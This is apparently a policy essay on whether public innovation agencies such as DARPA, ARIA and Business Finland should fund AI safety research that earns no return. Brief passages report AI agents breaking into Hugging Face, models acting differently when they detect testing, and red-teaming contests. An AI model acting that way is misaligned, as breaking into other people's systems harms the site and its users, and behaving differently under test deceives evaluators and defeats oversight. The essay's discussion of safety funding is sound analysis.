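# Public innovation agencies as funders of AI safety research with no commercial return

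## Why some AI safety work earns no return, and who pays for it now

Public innovation agencies are government bodies that pay companies, universities and research teams to develop new technology. The best known is DARPA, the US military's research agency, which paid for the network that grew into the internet. ARPA-E applies DARPA's methods to energy, Britain's version is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Finland's long-running national technology funder is Business Finland, formerly Tekes. Governments set up such agencies partly because private investors pass over some useful research. This includes some AI safety research, which could help everyone who builds or uses AI but leaves whoever produces it with nothing to sell. Whether innovation agencies should pay for this research depends first on why the market does not, and on how much other funders already give.

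The work consists of alignment research and evaluation. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and includes both practical work and pure theory. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes how the company, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, used signals from inside a language model during training to halve the rate at which the model made things up. On the theoretical side, mathematicians ask how a person could check the work of a system more capable than any human. Evaluation means testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and building the methods for such tests. A tester may have a model attack a copy of a company's network and record how far it breaks in. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) describes another form, a standing contest in which more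 than 15,000 people try to trick AI models into misbehaving.

### Research as a public good

The standard economic case for subsidising research is more than sixty years old. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated research as the production of information and concluded that a competitive market would not produce enough of it.

Information is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to pass on. Society therefore gains most when everyone who can use a discovery gets it free, but then its maker earns nothing. Charging for information is also hard because the first buyer can copy it cheaply and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Buyers can't judge its value before seeing it, and after seeing it they have no need to pay. Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, a metal is found to resist high heat. A rival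 who hears of this and tests related metals is using the discovery, but no workable patent law could make the rival pay for that use. Research is also risky, and full insurance against failure would weaken the researcher's motivation to succeed.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which is used only as an input to other research. He also saw a drawback when firms do manage to charge for research, because the price keeps some people from using what they could have had for free. Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and its maker cannot easily exclude anyone.

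Suppose a new method for testing AI models costs £10m to develop and is worth £1m to each of 50 users, or £50m to society. If the maker captures 5% of that value, it earns £2.5m and loses £7.5m on a project that leaves society £40m better off. To break even, it would have to collect £200,000 from every user. Users have no reason to pay once the method is public, but if the maker keeps it secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the test is any good. The £50m may also be too low, since much of the benefit of preventing an accident goes to people who are not customers of the maker or the users.

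Without a subsidy, a company might still pay for the method in the example if it were so large that its own use of the method was worth more than £10m. Arrow noted that a big corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer. This fits the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models and do a good deal of alignment research in-house. They acknowledge limits to their interest. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that OpenAI has an advantage in research that needs its most advanced models and very large computing power, and that outside teams should pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any single company's plans.

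Arrow's remedy was funding from government or another body not governed by profit and loss, but he did not promise that such a body would spend well. He left open how much it should spend in total and how it could keep researchers efficient while paying them for effort rather than results. He also cited the view of Charles Hitch, his RAND colleague, that government funders tend to avoid risky projects. The public-good argument is a reason for someone to pay for the research, but it doesn't settle who that should be.

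### What a venture fund needs

Venture capital is private money that buys shares in young companies. It tolerates failure better than almost any other kind of finance, but most uncertain research still can't attract it because the expected financial returns are too low.

A venture fund usually has about ten years to pay back its investors. In the CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), Scott Shane, a professor of entrepreneurship who also runs a venture fund, sets out a model portfolio of 100 investments of $1m each. Sixty return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times the money invested, ten return five times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. The portfolio returns $217m in total (Shane gives $260m, but the returns he lists do not add up to that). The best five investments return $122m, while the other 95 return only the $95m they cost.

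Real portfolios are nearly as lopsided. About 55% of start-ups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 closed at a loss, and the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced over half of gross returns, according to figures from Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf in Thought Economics' *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*. An investor therefore must believe each company could become enormous. If a $100m fund owns a tenth of a company when it sells its shares, the company must be worth $1bn for the sale to pay back the whole fund.

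Even if the maker of the £10m testing method captured all £50m of its value, which no one could, the return would be five times the cost. That would be a respectable result in Shane's portfolio, but not enough to make up for a fund's other losses. At 30% capture, the maker would turn £10m into £15m, which could sustain a small consultancy but not a venture fund, given its losses elsewhere. A team that plans to publish its method for free offers investors no revenue to share. Shane argues that investors gain more from avoiding losses and paying lower prices than from seeking very large successes. This makes the outlook for open research even worse, because investors can see the loss in advance.

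### Which safety work finds a buyer

Safety work sells when it protects the buyer. Many companies now let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, into their email and databases, and they fear that outsiders will hijack the agents. Gray Swan, the company behind the contest described above, sells software that blocks dangerous behaviour and tools that attack a customer's models to find weak points. Link reports that it raised $40m in May 2026 and has more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On the same day, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’* (Kahn, 2026) reported on a London start-up with a security and governance product for AI agents. In November, another firm raised $10m to trace the agents working inside a company and assign each one a human owner (Dina, 2026, *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents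 accountable*). There is also a market for paid testing, and laws that require developers to commission audits enlarge it.

Theoretical work mostly has no market. A proof about when a supervisor can trust a system's answers is an input to further research, the kind of work Arrow thought hardest to reward. Open test methods are almost as hard to sell, because a shared test gains value as more developers use it and more outsiders can inspect it, and charging for it or keeping it secret limits both. Negative results may be the clearest case of work that earns no return. A researcher who shows that a popular way of monitoring AI systems does not work saves other teams months of effort but has no one to charge for it. DARPA has also described problems of this kind as lacking a commercial payoff.

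Goodfire raised $150m at a valuation of $1.25bn to work on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, although this research looks as if it belongs with the theory. Anthropic had invested in the company's earlier $50m round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. This is evidence against the claim that venture capital will not fund alignment research, but Goodfire found things to sell. It offers customers finer control over their own models and extracts discoveries from scientific models, including a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. It also says it will keep investing in basic research. Its investors have no obvious reason to object while that research contributes to the products, but they would have a strong reason if it meant giving the products away.

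*Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes a smaller case, a London start-up that raised $2.2m for a tool that searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. One backer is the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gives heavily to AI safety charities. This case is harder to interpret because an investor with Tallinn's motives may accept odds that an ordinary fund would refuse.

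### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

Frontier AI companies pay for their own safety work, but how much they spend is unclear. OpenAI calls its investment heavy without giving a figure. Staff pay gives some idea of the scale. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that some of the people his foundation tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company.

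Outside the companies, philanthropy funds most of the independent research for which amounts are public, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. Its funding for technical AI safety rose from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $400m because it also counts work such as policy and training. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information.

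| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

Including the smaller funders listed in the bulletin, the total is roughly $550m for 2025 and $1.8bn for 2026. These totals count some money twice, where one funder gives through another. The 2026 figure is also uncertain. In March, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not grow dramatically that year, but by May a colleague, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected about $1bn.

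Single organisations now receive sums that would have been a large share of the field's income a few years ago. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces funding for a non-profit laboratory that plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. Its backers include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Redwood Research, another non-profit, received $36m from Coefficient in November 2025. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in to analyse the breach. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger, who runs Coefficient, says that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an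 interest in praising a grant his own organisation made, but it is hard to see which customer would have paid to have Redwood ready before the breach.

Governments fund their own testing bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Berger says such government institutes have struggled to keep staff. AISI also created the Alignment Project, which gives outside researchers grants, typically of £50,000 to £1m. The fund exceeds £27m (about $36m), roughly the size of Coefficient's one grant to Redwood. OpenAI contributed $7.5m, about a fifth of the total, and says its money does not influence which projects AISI selects.

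The growth of philanthropy weakens the plainest argument for public money, that nobody else will pay. Part of the shortage is now of people who can spend money well, rather than of money itself. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would move more than $30m in the first year, and that each unfilled post usually leaves millions unspent for another year. The foundation closed an open call for proposals because staff were busy finding founders for projects that no applicant had proposed. One commenter doubted this account and named five organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo, that could each use another $10m immediately. The reply was that some want donors other than Coefficient, some could use the money but not well enough to clear its bar, and others are waiting for a member of staff to look at them. Only the last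 group is held back by a shortage of grantmakers. The first needs more independent donors, and a public agency could help with that directly.

### Giving that depends on AI share prices

Those independent donors may become harder to find, because more and more of the money comes from AI companies' shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Coefficient is a partial exception, because most of the $7bn it has given away, across all causes, came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the next wave of gifts.

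Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370bn in new philanthropic assets. Berger reckons that if the owners spent a tenth of that each year, about $40bn a year would go to all causes combined. Fortune (2026) puts total US giving in 2025 at $617bn, so this would add more than 6%. The share that would go to AI safety is unknown. Berger says he has basically no idea how much will reach Coefficient, since Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves.

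Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the value of frontier AI companies. If their shares fell sharply, donors who hold them would have less to give just as the companies were looking to cut their own research budgets. A slump might also slow the development of new models and so reduce the need for some new safety work. But the models already in use would still need testing, and a research team that breaks up for lack of money does not quickly re-form. A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares also has a conflict of interest when funding the people who may have to report that an Anthropic model is dangerous.

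Tax revenue follows AI share prices much less closely. Governments could use it to fund safety work in several ways, which differ in who picks the projects and what the funder wants in return.

| Funding model | How it works | What the funder wants back |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA model (DARPA, ARPA-E, ARIA) | Expert programme managers on short terms design a programme, choose its projects and can stop them | A technical result that someone goes on to use |
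| National grant and loan agency (Tekes, Business Finland) | Officials give grants and loans to companies and research groups for their own projects | New business and growth; repayment of loans |
| Government-backed investor (In-Q-Tel, which the CIA set up) | A non-profit investor puts public money into start-ups | Products that government agencies can use |
| Focused research organization | A non-profit team works for a few years on one tool, dataset or method | Release of the finished work |

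## The case for expert programme managers: DARPA, ARPA-E and ARIA

AI safety funders are short of people who can spot good projects and start the ones nobody has proposed. An agency on the ARPA model relies on such people as its programme managers and trusts each of them with tens of millions of dollars. DARPA has worked roughly this way since the US government founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. By 2018 it had about 100 programme managers and about $3bn a year to spend on outside research. ARPA-E followed in 2009, and the UK Parliament created ARIA in 2022.

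Supporters of expert programme managers argue that nobody can predict the result of a new line of work, so expert reviewers often disagree about bold proposals. A funder that averages their scores therefore ends up with the proposals that no reviewer objects to. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that reviewers are biased against novelty and argues that one expert's judgement can correct for this. A single manager can also introduce researchers who have never met, or change a project's target halfway through, which a panel that meets once cannot do.

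Supporters of this model accept a high rate of failure. *Visions of ARPA* (2020), edited by Mansfield and Owen for the think tank Policy Exchange, made the case for a British agency before ARIA existed. It argued that such an agency would be too cautious if more than half of its projects fully succeeded. It wanted ministers and the National Audit Office to accept that most projects would fail and to judge the agency by the impact of its successes. A venture fund also relies on a few large successes to make up for many failures, but a public agency does not need to profit from them. It can therefore fund a method that would greatly benefit the public even if its developer could earn nothing from it.

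Most of the evidence for this argument is historical. DARPA gets credit for its part in the internet, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft, but Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two researchers who had ever had access to its internal archives. They also point out that breakthroughs are too rare to be counted between one budget renewal and the next. All four researchers on that paper took part in an official review of ARPA-E, so they know that agency well but are not complete outsiders. William Schneider, a US defence adviser who wrote the foreword to *Visions of ARPA*, admires DARPA and supported a British version, yet described attempts to copy the agency as "unblemished by success". He suspected that the US energy department's existing laboratories would have done as well with ARPA-E's money.

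### The life of a programme

Azoulay and colleagues identify four elements of the ARPA model, listed here in the order they arise in a programme: a flexible organisation, bottom-up programme design, discretion in choosing projects, and active management of those projects against milestones.

DARPA and ARPA-E can hire programme managers outside civil service rules, which lets them recruit quickly and offer more competitive salaries. These managers come from universities, companies and other parts of government, stay for three to five years, and often leave for senior posts. They have few layers of officials above them. At ARPA-E, all programme managers report to one deputy director, and the agency's director reports straight to the energy secretary. Both agencies can also write unusual contracts, and a DARPA manager can get millions of dollars to a researcher almost overnight. Hiring could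 still be a weak point for a safety programme, given what big AI companies pay safety researchers. A short term probably helps, since a researcher would give up only a few years of that pay.

A new manager at ARPA-E may spend up to 18 months of a 36-month contract designing a single programme. The agency does not assign the topic, but it can influence the choice through hiring, for instance by recruiting a geologist in the hope of a geothermal energy programme. The manager talks to researchers and companies, holds workshops, and looks for an obstacle that a modest sum could remove. The agency's leaders then accept the plan or ask the manager to explore further.

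The plan usually includes a numerical target. For a 2010 programme on storing electricity for the grid, ARPA-E would fund only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, low enough to transform the industry. Manufacturers later adopted the same figure as a benchmark, so the target had an effect beyond the projects ARPA-E funded.

Once the leaders approve a plan, teams apply for money. In an example from Azoulay and colleagues, ten teams share $30m equally. DARPA's managers can choose teams without asking outside reviewers. ARPA-E, which is more exposed to political criticism, collects reviews, but its managers often depart from the scores. They tend to pick approaches that compete with or complement one another, and they may put teams together themselves. When DARPA commissioned the network that grew into the internet, its manager Robert Taylor passed over the defence company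 Raytheon for an assembled group that he thought was a better cultural fit.

Projects then run for about three years. Teams report every quarter, and the manager can rewrite a milestone, add money, extend the work or cancel it. Most public research funders give up this control once they have made a grant, and some evidence supports them. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute lets the scientists it funds choose and change their own direction, and they publish more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose government grants tie them to fixed aims. Azoulay, who co-wrote the study that found this, and his colleagues reply that an ARPA agency also explores, but mostly through its manager, whose quality is therefore crucial. They also suspect that the four elements work best together, since a manager who picks risky projects needs the power to correct mistakes, but no one had tested this.

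A manager on a three-year contract who takes 18 months to design a programme of three-year projects will leave 18 months before the projects end. Somebody who did not choose the projects must then decide which ones to stop.

### HACMS: paying for proof that software is safe

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme came close to AI safety work in both its aim and its economics. It used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software does what its specification requires. Provided its assumptions hold, a proof covers every case, not just the ones someone tested.

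Methods for proving software correct were decades old, but few companies had paid for full proofs. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains why. The makers of seL4, a small verified core for operating systems, wrote about 10,000 lines of code and then 480,000 lines of proof. They spent two person-years on the software, 11 on proving it correct and nine on improving their tools. A company that does full proofs reaches the market late, often with a slower product. It also gains little protection from lawsuits, because society has not traditionally held software makers responsible for flaws in their code. Companies did pay for cheaper checks that fitted their schedules. Facebook built a tool that examines each change to its apps in under ten minutes, but it rules out only a few kinds of bug.

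Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist, joined DARPA as a programme manager in 2011. Her talk *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* set out the aim of the programme of the same name (HACMS), which was to build tools that would generate software from a specification, along with a machine-checkable proof. DARPA briefed prospective teams at a proposers' day on 21 February 2012. Universities and companies took part, and the work ran in three 18-month phases. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) lists $23.9m for HACMS in the 2014 fiscal year, $24m in 2015 and a request for $34.5m in 2016. The 2014 and 2015 figures are each about two-thirds of the cost of AISI's entire Alignment Project.

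The researchers worked on four types of vehicle. Everyone in the programme had access to a hobbyist's quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers applied what they learned to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. DARPA also paid for a red team, professional hackers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Before the rebuilding began, the red team had six weeks with the vehicles and all their source code. Fisher told AFCEA, a military electronics association, that the team took over all four types of vehicle. They seized control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

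In the first phase, a team led by the aviation electronics firm Rockwell Collins rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines. The team proved that the new code was free of memory errors, which hackers often exploit, and that the quadcopter would discard malformed messages and those from unauthorised senders. It also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on any valid message that arrived. According to Fisher, in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, the red team sat in on design meetings and had another six weeks with the code, but failed to break in.

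Engineers can rarely replace all the software in a vehicle, so for the harder test in the second phase, the team used seL4 to divide the onboard computer into sealed compartments, one for critical functions and one for ordinary, unverified camera software. DARPA then gave the attackers full control of the camera compartment. They wrecked the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight, even when they attacked the quadcopter in the air. The helicopter reached its flight tests 18 months ahead of schedule. According to DARPA's case study *HACMS*, the red team later repeated the attack on the helicopter with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it flew. McKenna (2017) reported on the closing demonstrations in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*.

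These accounts come mostly from people with a stake in the programme. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards each managed it, and Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award* is an announcement by one of the companies it funded. But the quadcopter's code is public, and DARPA reports that participants in a challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON also failed to break in.

The result's limits are clearer than its reliability. HACMS dealt with coding errors, assumed that the hardware worked, and excluded attackers with physical access to the vehicle. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the programme also did not consider commands that look harmless but cause a drone to fail. An AI agent raises this problem constantly, because it can do damage using only the access its owner gave it. Compartments like those in HACMS could help contain an AI system, but a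 proof about the compartment would not make the system inside it behave as people intend.

DARPA had hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs, and that suppliers would then use their new skills on civilian products such as pacemakers. It has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and a US defence act required the Pentagon to study them, but adoption has been slow. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Fisher's view that defence companies had the tools but were well behind where they should be in using them. DARPA was still offering seed money to companies that make the tools, and its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months, jointly funded with the armed services, to work out what adoption costs. HACMS removed much of the doubt about whether the technology worked, but not the expense and the lack of liability that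 had put buyers off.

### Does AI safety work suit the model?

DARPA could run HACMS because the problem suited its methods. Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for a suitable field: a mission with measurable goals, an early-stage technology, and a market that fails to bring ideas into use. Alignment research and evaluation differ on all three.

#### A mission with measurable goals

A programme manager needs numbers to set milestones and decide which projects to stop. The BRAIN Initiative is a US government effort to revolutionise the understanding of the human brain. Azoulay and colleagues give it as an example of a poor fit for this kind of management, because nobody has a practical way to measure that understanding.

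Alignment research has the same difficulty, which is the strongest objection to giving it to an ARPA agency. Researchers have no agreed measure of how reliably an AI system does what people intend. They can count particular failures, as Goodfire did when it halved the rate at which a model made things up. But failures may be more common in situations that nobody has tried, and a capable model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. In theoretical work, a proof is either valid or not, but a mathematician cannot promise one by month 18, and the proof may apply only to an idealised system that no company builds.

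HACMS suggests a partial solution to this problem. Computer security has no single measure either, so DARPA tested something narrower, whether skilled attackers with the source code could take control of the vehicle within six weeks. The manager of an alignment programme could similarly have one team train a harmful habit into a model while other teams compete to find it. However, a planted habit may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training, so the teams would be working on a stand-in for the real problem, whereas DARPA's hackers attacked the actual helicopter. A manager who needs a number might also fund whatever work produces one and neglect the rest of the field.

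Evaluation suits the programme-manager model much better. A manager can measure what share of planted dangerous abilities a test detects, how often two laboratories get the same result, and how much each run costs. These measures are enough to write milestones, although it is harder to establish whether laboratory results predict real-world harm, because serious accidents are rare.

#### A technology at an early stage

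Technologies tend to improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as researchers run out of easy gains, so progress plotted against effort forms an S-shaped curve. The ARPA model works best near the start of this curve, when a technology exists but few people have worked on it. It is not suited to refining established products or to basic research done for its own sake.

Evaluation meets this condition, since its methods exist but are immature. So does interpretability, where researchers can already influence real models by altering their internal parts. Alignment theory probably comes too early. DARPA would not have funded HACMS without seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert, which gave it some confidence of success. Research institutes in Australia and France had already spent many person-years building them. Other kinds of funding would have to produce comparable foundations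 for alignment theory, and Azoulay and colleagues describe ARPA agencies as a complement to other research funders, not a substitute.

The speed of AI development complicates both kinds of work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme manager David Dalrymple describes dropping a selection round close to its deadline because AI models were improving faster than expected. He needed only a conversation with colleagues and a call to the chief executive. Few grant committees could act so quickly, but the episode also shows how soon AI progress can make a carefully designed programme out of date.

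#### A market that fails to carry ideas into use

Azoulay and colleagues look for obstacles between an invention and its use. New energy technology needs a lot of capital and must immediately compete with established suppliers. Medicines have an easier path because large drug companies routinely buy promising products from smaller firms.

Alignment research clearly suffers from underinvestment, for the reasons Arrow gave, but the obstacles to its use vary. Its main users are a few frontier AI companies, which can adopt a new training method without building a factory and have good reason to do so if it also improves the product. If the method delays a release or uses scarce computing power, they face the same choice that software makers faced over formal proofs, and a successful research programme would not change their incentives.

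Evaluation has an advantage because governments are customers for it. AISI and CAISI test models themselves and could adopt new methods much as the armed forces adopt DARPA's inventions. Azoulay and colleagues consider it especially difficult to move research into use where no public customer exists. An ARPA agency would therefore do best to begin with evaluation and the more practical parts of alignment research, and to leave most theory to funders that do not need milestones.

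### How ARIA differs from DARPA in law

British ministers wanted a version of the US model, and by November 2025 ARIA had chosen Fisher as its next chief executive. But ARIA's legal position differs from DARPA's. DARPA is part of the US Department of Defense, and its work must serve national security. Politicians have sometimes read that duty narrowly. Under President Nixon, Congress required military-funded research to relate directly to a specific military function, and DARPA moved away from long-term research.

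ARIA has no such fixed mission. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, it may fund research in any science, including the social sciences, in Britain or abroad. It has only to consider the desirability of benefiting the UK through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life. It can therefore fund AI safety research without showing a military use or a commercial return. But ARIA has no equivalent of the armed forces waiting to use its results. Mansfield and Owen thought the government would have to fill this gap, for example by changing how it buys technology.

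Ministers also have limited power over ARIA, which is a separate legal body and not part of the Crown. The science minister's department appoints the chair, but the chair appoints the executives, and the minister can refuse consent only on grounds of national security. A minister can also order ARIA to do something, or to stop, on the same grounds. These powers may matter more for AI than for most subjects, since governments increasingly treat advanced AI as a security concern.

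ARIA's founding Act lets it give particular weight to research with large potential benefits but a high risk of failure. In its *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy expected ARIA to achieve only a small fraction of its ambitious goals in full. No minister can dissolve the agency before February 2032, and after that both Houses of Parliament would have to agree. But the Act guarantees no minimum funding. The government planned to give ARIA £800m at the start, and ministers can attach conditions to each grant.

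ARIA can make grants and loans, award prizes, invest in companies and accept gifts. A stake in a company would be of little use for safety research that its makers intend to give away, but philanthropists could add to a public programme through gifts. The Act does not mention programme managers. The department expected ARIA to use them, and it does, but a later leadership could choose projects some other way without asking Parliament.

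The public has fewer ways to check those choices than it has with most British agencies. A House of Lords briefing on the bill records MPs' concerns about ARIA's accountability, especially its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. ARIA must publish an annual report, and the state's auditor examines its accounts, but neither requires programme managers to explain publicly why they funded one alignment team and not another.

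## The case for a national grant and loan agency: Tekes and Business Finland

ARIA's programme managers decide what they want to exist and then look for people who can build it. At a national grant and loan agency, companies and universities propose projects, and officials decide which to support and on what terms. Finland set up such an agency, Tekes, in 1983 and merged it with the export promotion body Finpro in 2018 to form Business Finland.

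Tekes existed to make Finnish industry and services more competitive. In 2001 it awarded €387m, according to Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen's *Evaluating innovation policy* (2008). Companies received €211m of this for research and development, and the rest paid for feasibility studies and public-sector research.

Business Finland is much bigger than Tekes was. Its annual accounts, *Tilinpäätös 2025*, show awards of €1.1bn in 2025, with €932m going to companies and €166m to research organisations. That total includes €312m for six large clean-industry investments, so the €743m in innovation funding is the better comparison with Tekes. About 4% of that €743m would pay for AISI's entire Alignment Project. For 2026, the Finnish economy ministry's agreement with the agency, *Ministeriön ja viraston välinen tulossopimus 2026–2029* (2026), authorises €633m in grants and €157m in loans. In June, Business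 Finland's *Demand for R&D funding reaches record levels* (2026) forecast nearly €1bn for 2027.

### From application to repayment

Business Finland's *Research, development and piloting* (2024) sets out the rules for companies. These applied in spring 2026, but some details may have changed since September, when Business Finland (2026) announced a renewal of the service.

A company can apply if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50m or a balance sheet of up to €43m. Medium-sized companies with a group turnover of up to €300m also qualify. Both groups must aim for significant international growth. Larger companies can get money for joint projects with smaller ones.

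A company first answers questions online. If it looks likely to grow abroad, it can book a meeting with an adviser. Its application includes a project plan, a budget and a description of the market and the company's competitive advantage. Smaller companies add a month-by-month cash-flow forecast.

Officials then grade the project. *Evaluating innovation policy* was written by three economists, one of whom spent most of a year at Tekes and sat in on its decisions. Officials there scored applications on several scales, but two mattered most.

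| Grade | Technical challenge | Market risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None identifiable |
| 1 | New only to the applicant | Small |
| 2 | New to the applicant's network or region | Considerable |
| 3 | National state of the art | Big |
| 4 | Demanding by international standards | Very big |
| 5 | International state of the art | Unbearable |

Between 2000 and 2002, successful applications averaged 2.3 for technical challenge and rejected ones 1.5. Average market risk was almost the same, at 2.2 for successful applications and 2.3 for rejected ones. Officials seem to have rewarded technical ambition without avoiding commercial uncertainty, which is encouraging for funding difficult research. But the market-risk scale has no grade for a project that will never enter a market.

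Tekes also considered benefits to society and the difference its money would make. Business Finland still applies a strict version of the second test, funding a project only if the company would otherwise drop it, shrink it or carry it out much more slowly. In 2025 it rejected 45% of applications for innovation funding. The median wait for a decision was 70 days for small and medium-sized companies and 127 days for large ones.

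Whether the agency offers a grant or a loan depends on how close the work is to the market. Grants pay for research that produces new knowledge but not yet a finished product. A small or medium-sized company gets 50% of its costs, or 60% if the whole project is industrial research, meaning planned research to gain knowledge for new or much better products. Larger eligible companies get ten percentage points less.

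Loans pay for developing and piloting products. They normally cover up to half of the cost, or 70% if the company can justify it. The interest rate is three percentage points below the government's base rate, with a minimum of 1%, and most borrowers need no collateral. A company has seven or ten years to repay and usually repays nothing for the first three or five.

For both grants and loans, the company pays its bills first and claims the money afterwards, apart from a 30% advance on a loan. Business Finland also holds back at least 10% of a grant and 20% of a loan until it has approved the final report. A small safety laboratory with little cash would struggle with these terms even if its project qualified.

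Business Finland may waive part of a company's loan if the project fails. *Usein kysytyt kysymykset*, the agency's page of frequently asked questions, explains that a company can ask to turn its loan into a grant if the project fails technically or the results disappoint despite hard work. In 2025 the agency made 136 decisions to waive debt, worth €36.8m, or about 3% of the €1.17bn that companies owed. It lost another €25m in ordinary bad debts.

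A forgivable loan is a kind of insurance, but because the state forgives it only after a serious attempt, it should weaken a company's motivation less than the full insurance that Arrow warned about. In principle, the state can also forgive the loan if a project works but produces nothing the company can use in its business. But Business Finland would be unlikely to lend to a company that planned from the start to give its results away.

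### What supporters can offer a safety programme

Agencies like this are attractive mainly because they already exist. Sweden has Vinnova, Switzerland has Innosuisse and France has Bpifrance. A ministry might only have to add an aim to its agreement with an existing agency, whereas Britain needed an Act of Parliament to create ARIA.

Such an agency can also handle many grants. Business Finland's staff spent 224 person-years on funding in 2025 and approved 2,570 awards. In recent years, this work has cost about 2% to 3% of the money awarded. A safety programme would need experts to judge the applications, but it could use the agency's existing payment and auditing systems. That would relieve only part of the shortage of grantmakers, because an agency that mostly waits for applications does little to start projects that nobody has proposed.

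Supporters also point to shared risk. In Business Finland's *Sprint funding to encourage ambitious R&D continues*, director general Lassi Noponen argues that companies would often not take bold risks without support, and that good research has benefits far beyond the company that does it. This is close to Arrow's argument, although Noponen is talking about companies that hope to profit.

The agency can also pay companies and universities to work together. In its annual "leading company" competitions, a large firm proposes to build a group of partners to work on a major problem. Business Finland (2026) counted more than 1,000 R&D projects in these groups. In a safety project of this kind, academic researchers could test AI systems inside the companies that use them.

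The remaining argument is that an agency could take on safety work by changing its criteria. Business Finland has shown that it can respond to new technology by launching a generative AI campaign, part of a wider digital effort that distributed €257m, mostly to large companies. The other parts covered 6G networks, the data economy, defence and digital resilience, and quantum computing. No part of the effort was called an AI safety programme, and the evaluators' published findings do not show how much of the money, if any, went to testing AI for dangerous behaviour. The evaluators called the AI campaign agile but too short. At the end of 2025 Business Finland dropped the system of "missions" to which the campaign belonged, and it could drop a safety aim in the same way at the next change of strategy.

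Climate policy is a better test of what a new aim achieves. In 2025, 58% of the projects that Business Finland funded served at least one climate goal, above its target of 45%. Yet consultants who reviewed its sustainability work that year found that it had changed companies' behaviour very little. The most committed companies would have been ambitious anyway, and the less committed ones did not think the agency had influenced their attitudes. Business Finland had also built fewer sustainability requirements into its funding than comparable agencies, including Vinnova. Stricter rules might still work, and the consultants wanted the agency to make sustainability part of its funding criteria. But clean technology has customers, which safety research with no commercial return lacks, so a safety target without new funding rules would probably attract projects that companies could already sell.

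### How much research the money adds

A subsidy has no additionality if the company would have done the same research without it. Additionality is hard to measure because companies that apply for support differ from those that don't. The median applicant to Tekes had 26 employees, while the median company that could have applied but did not had five.

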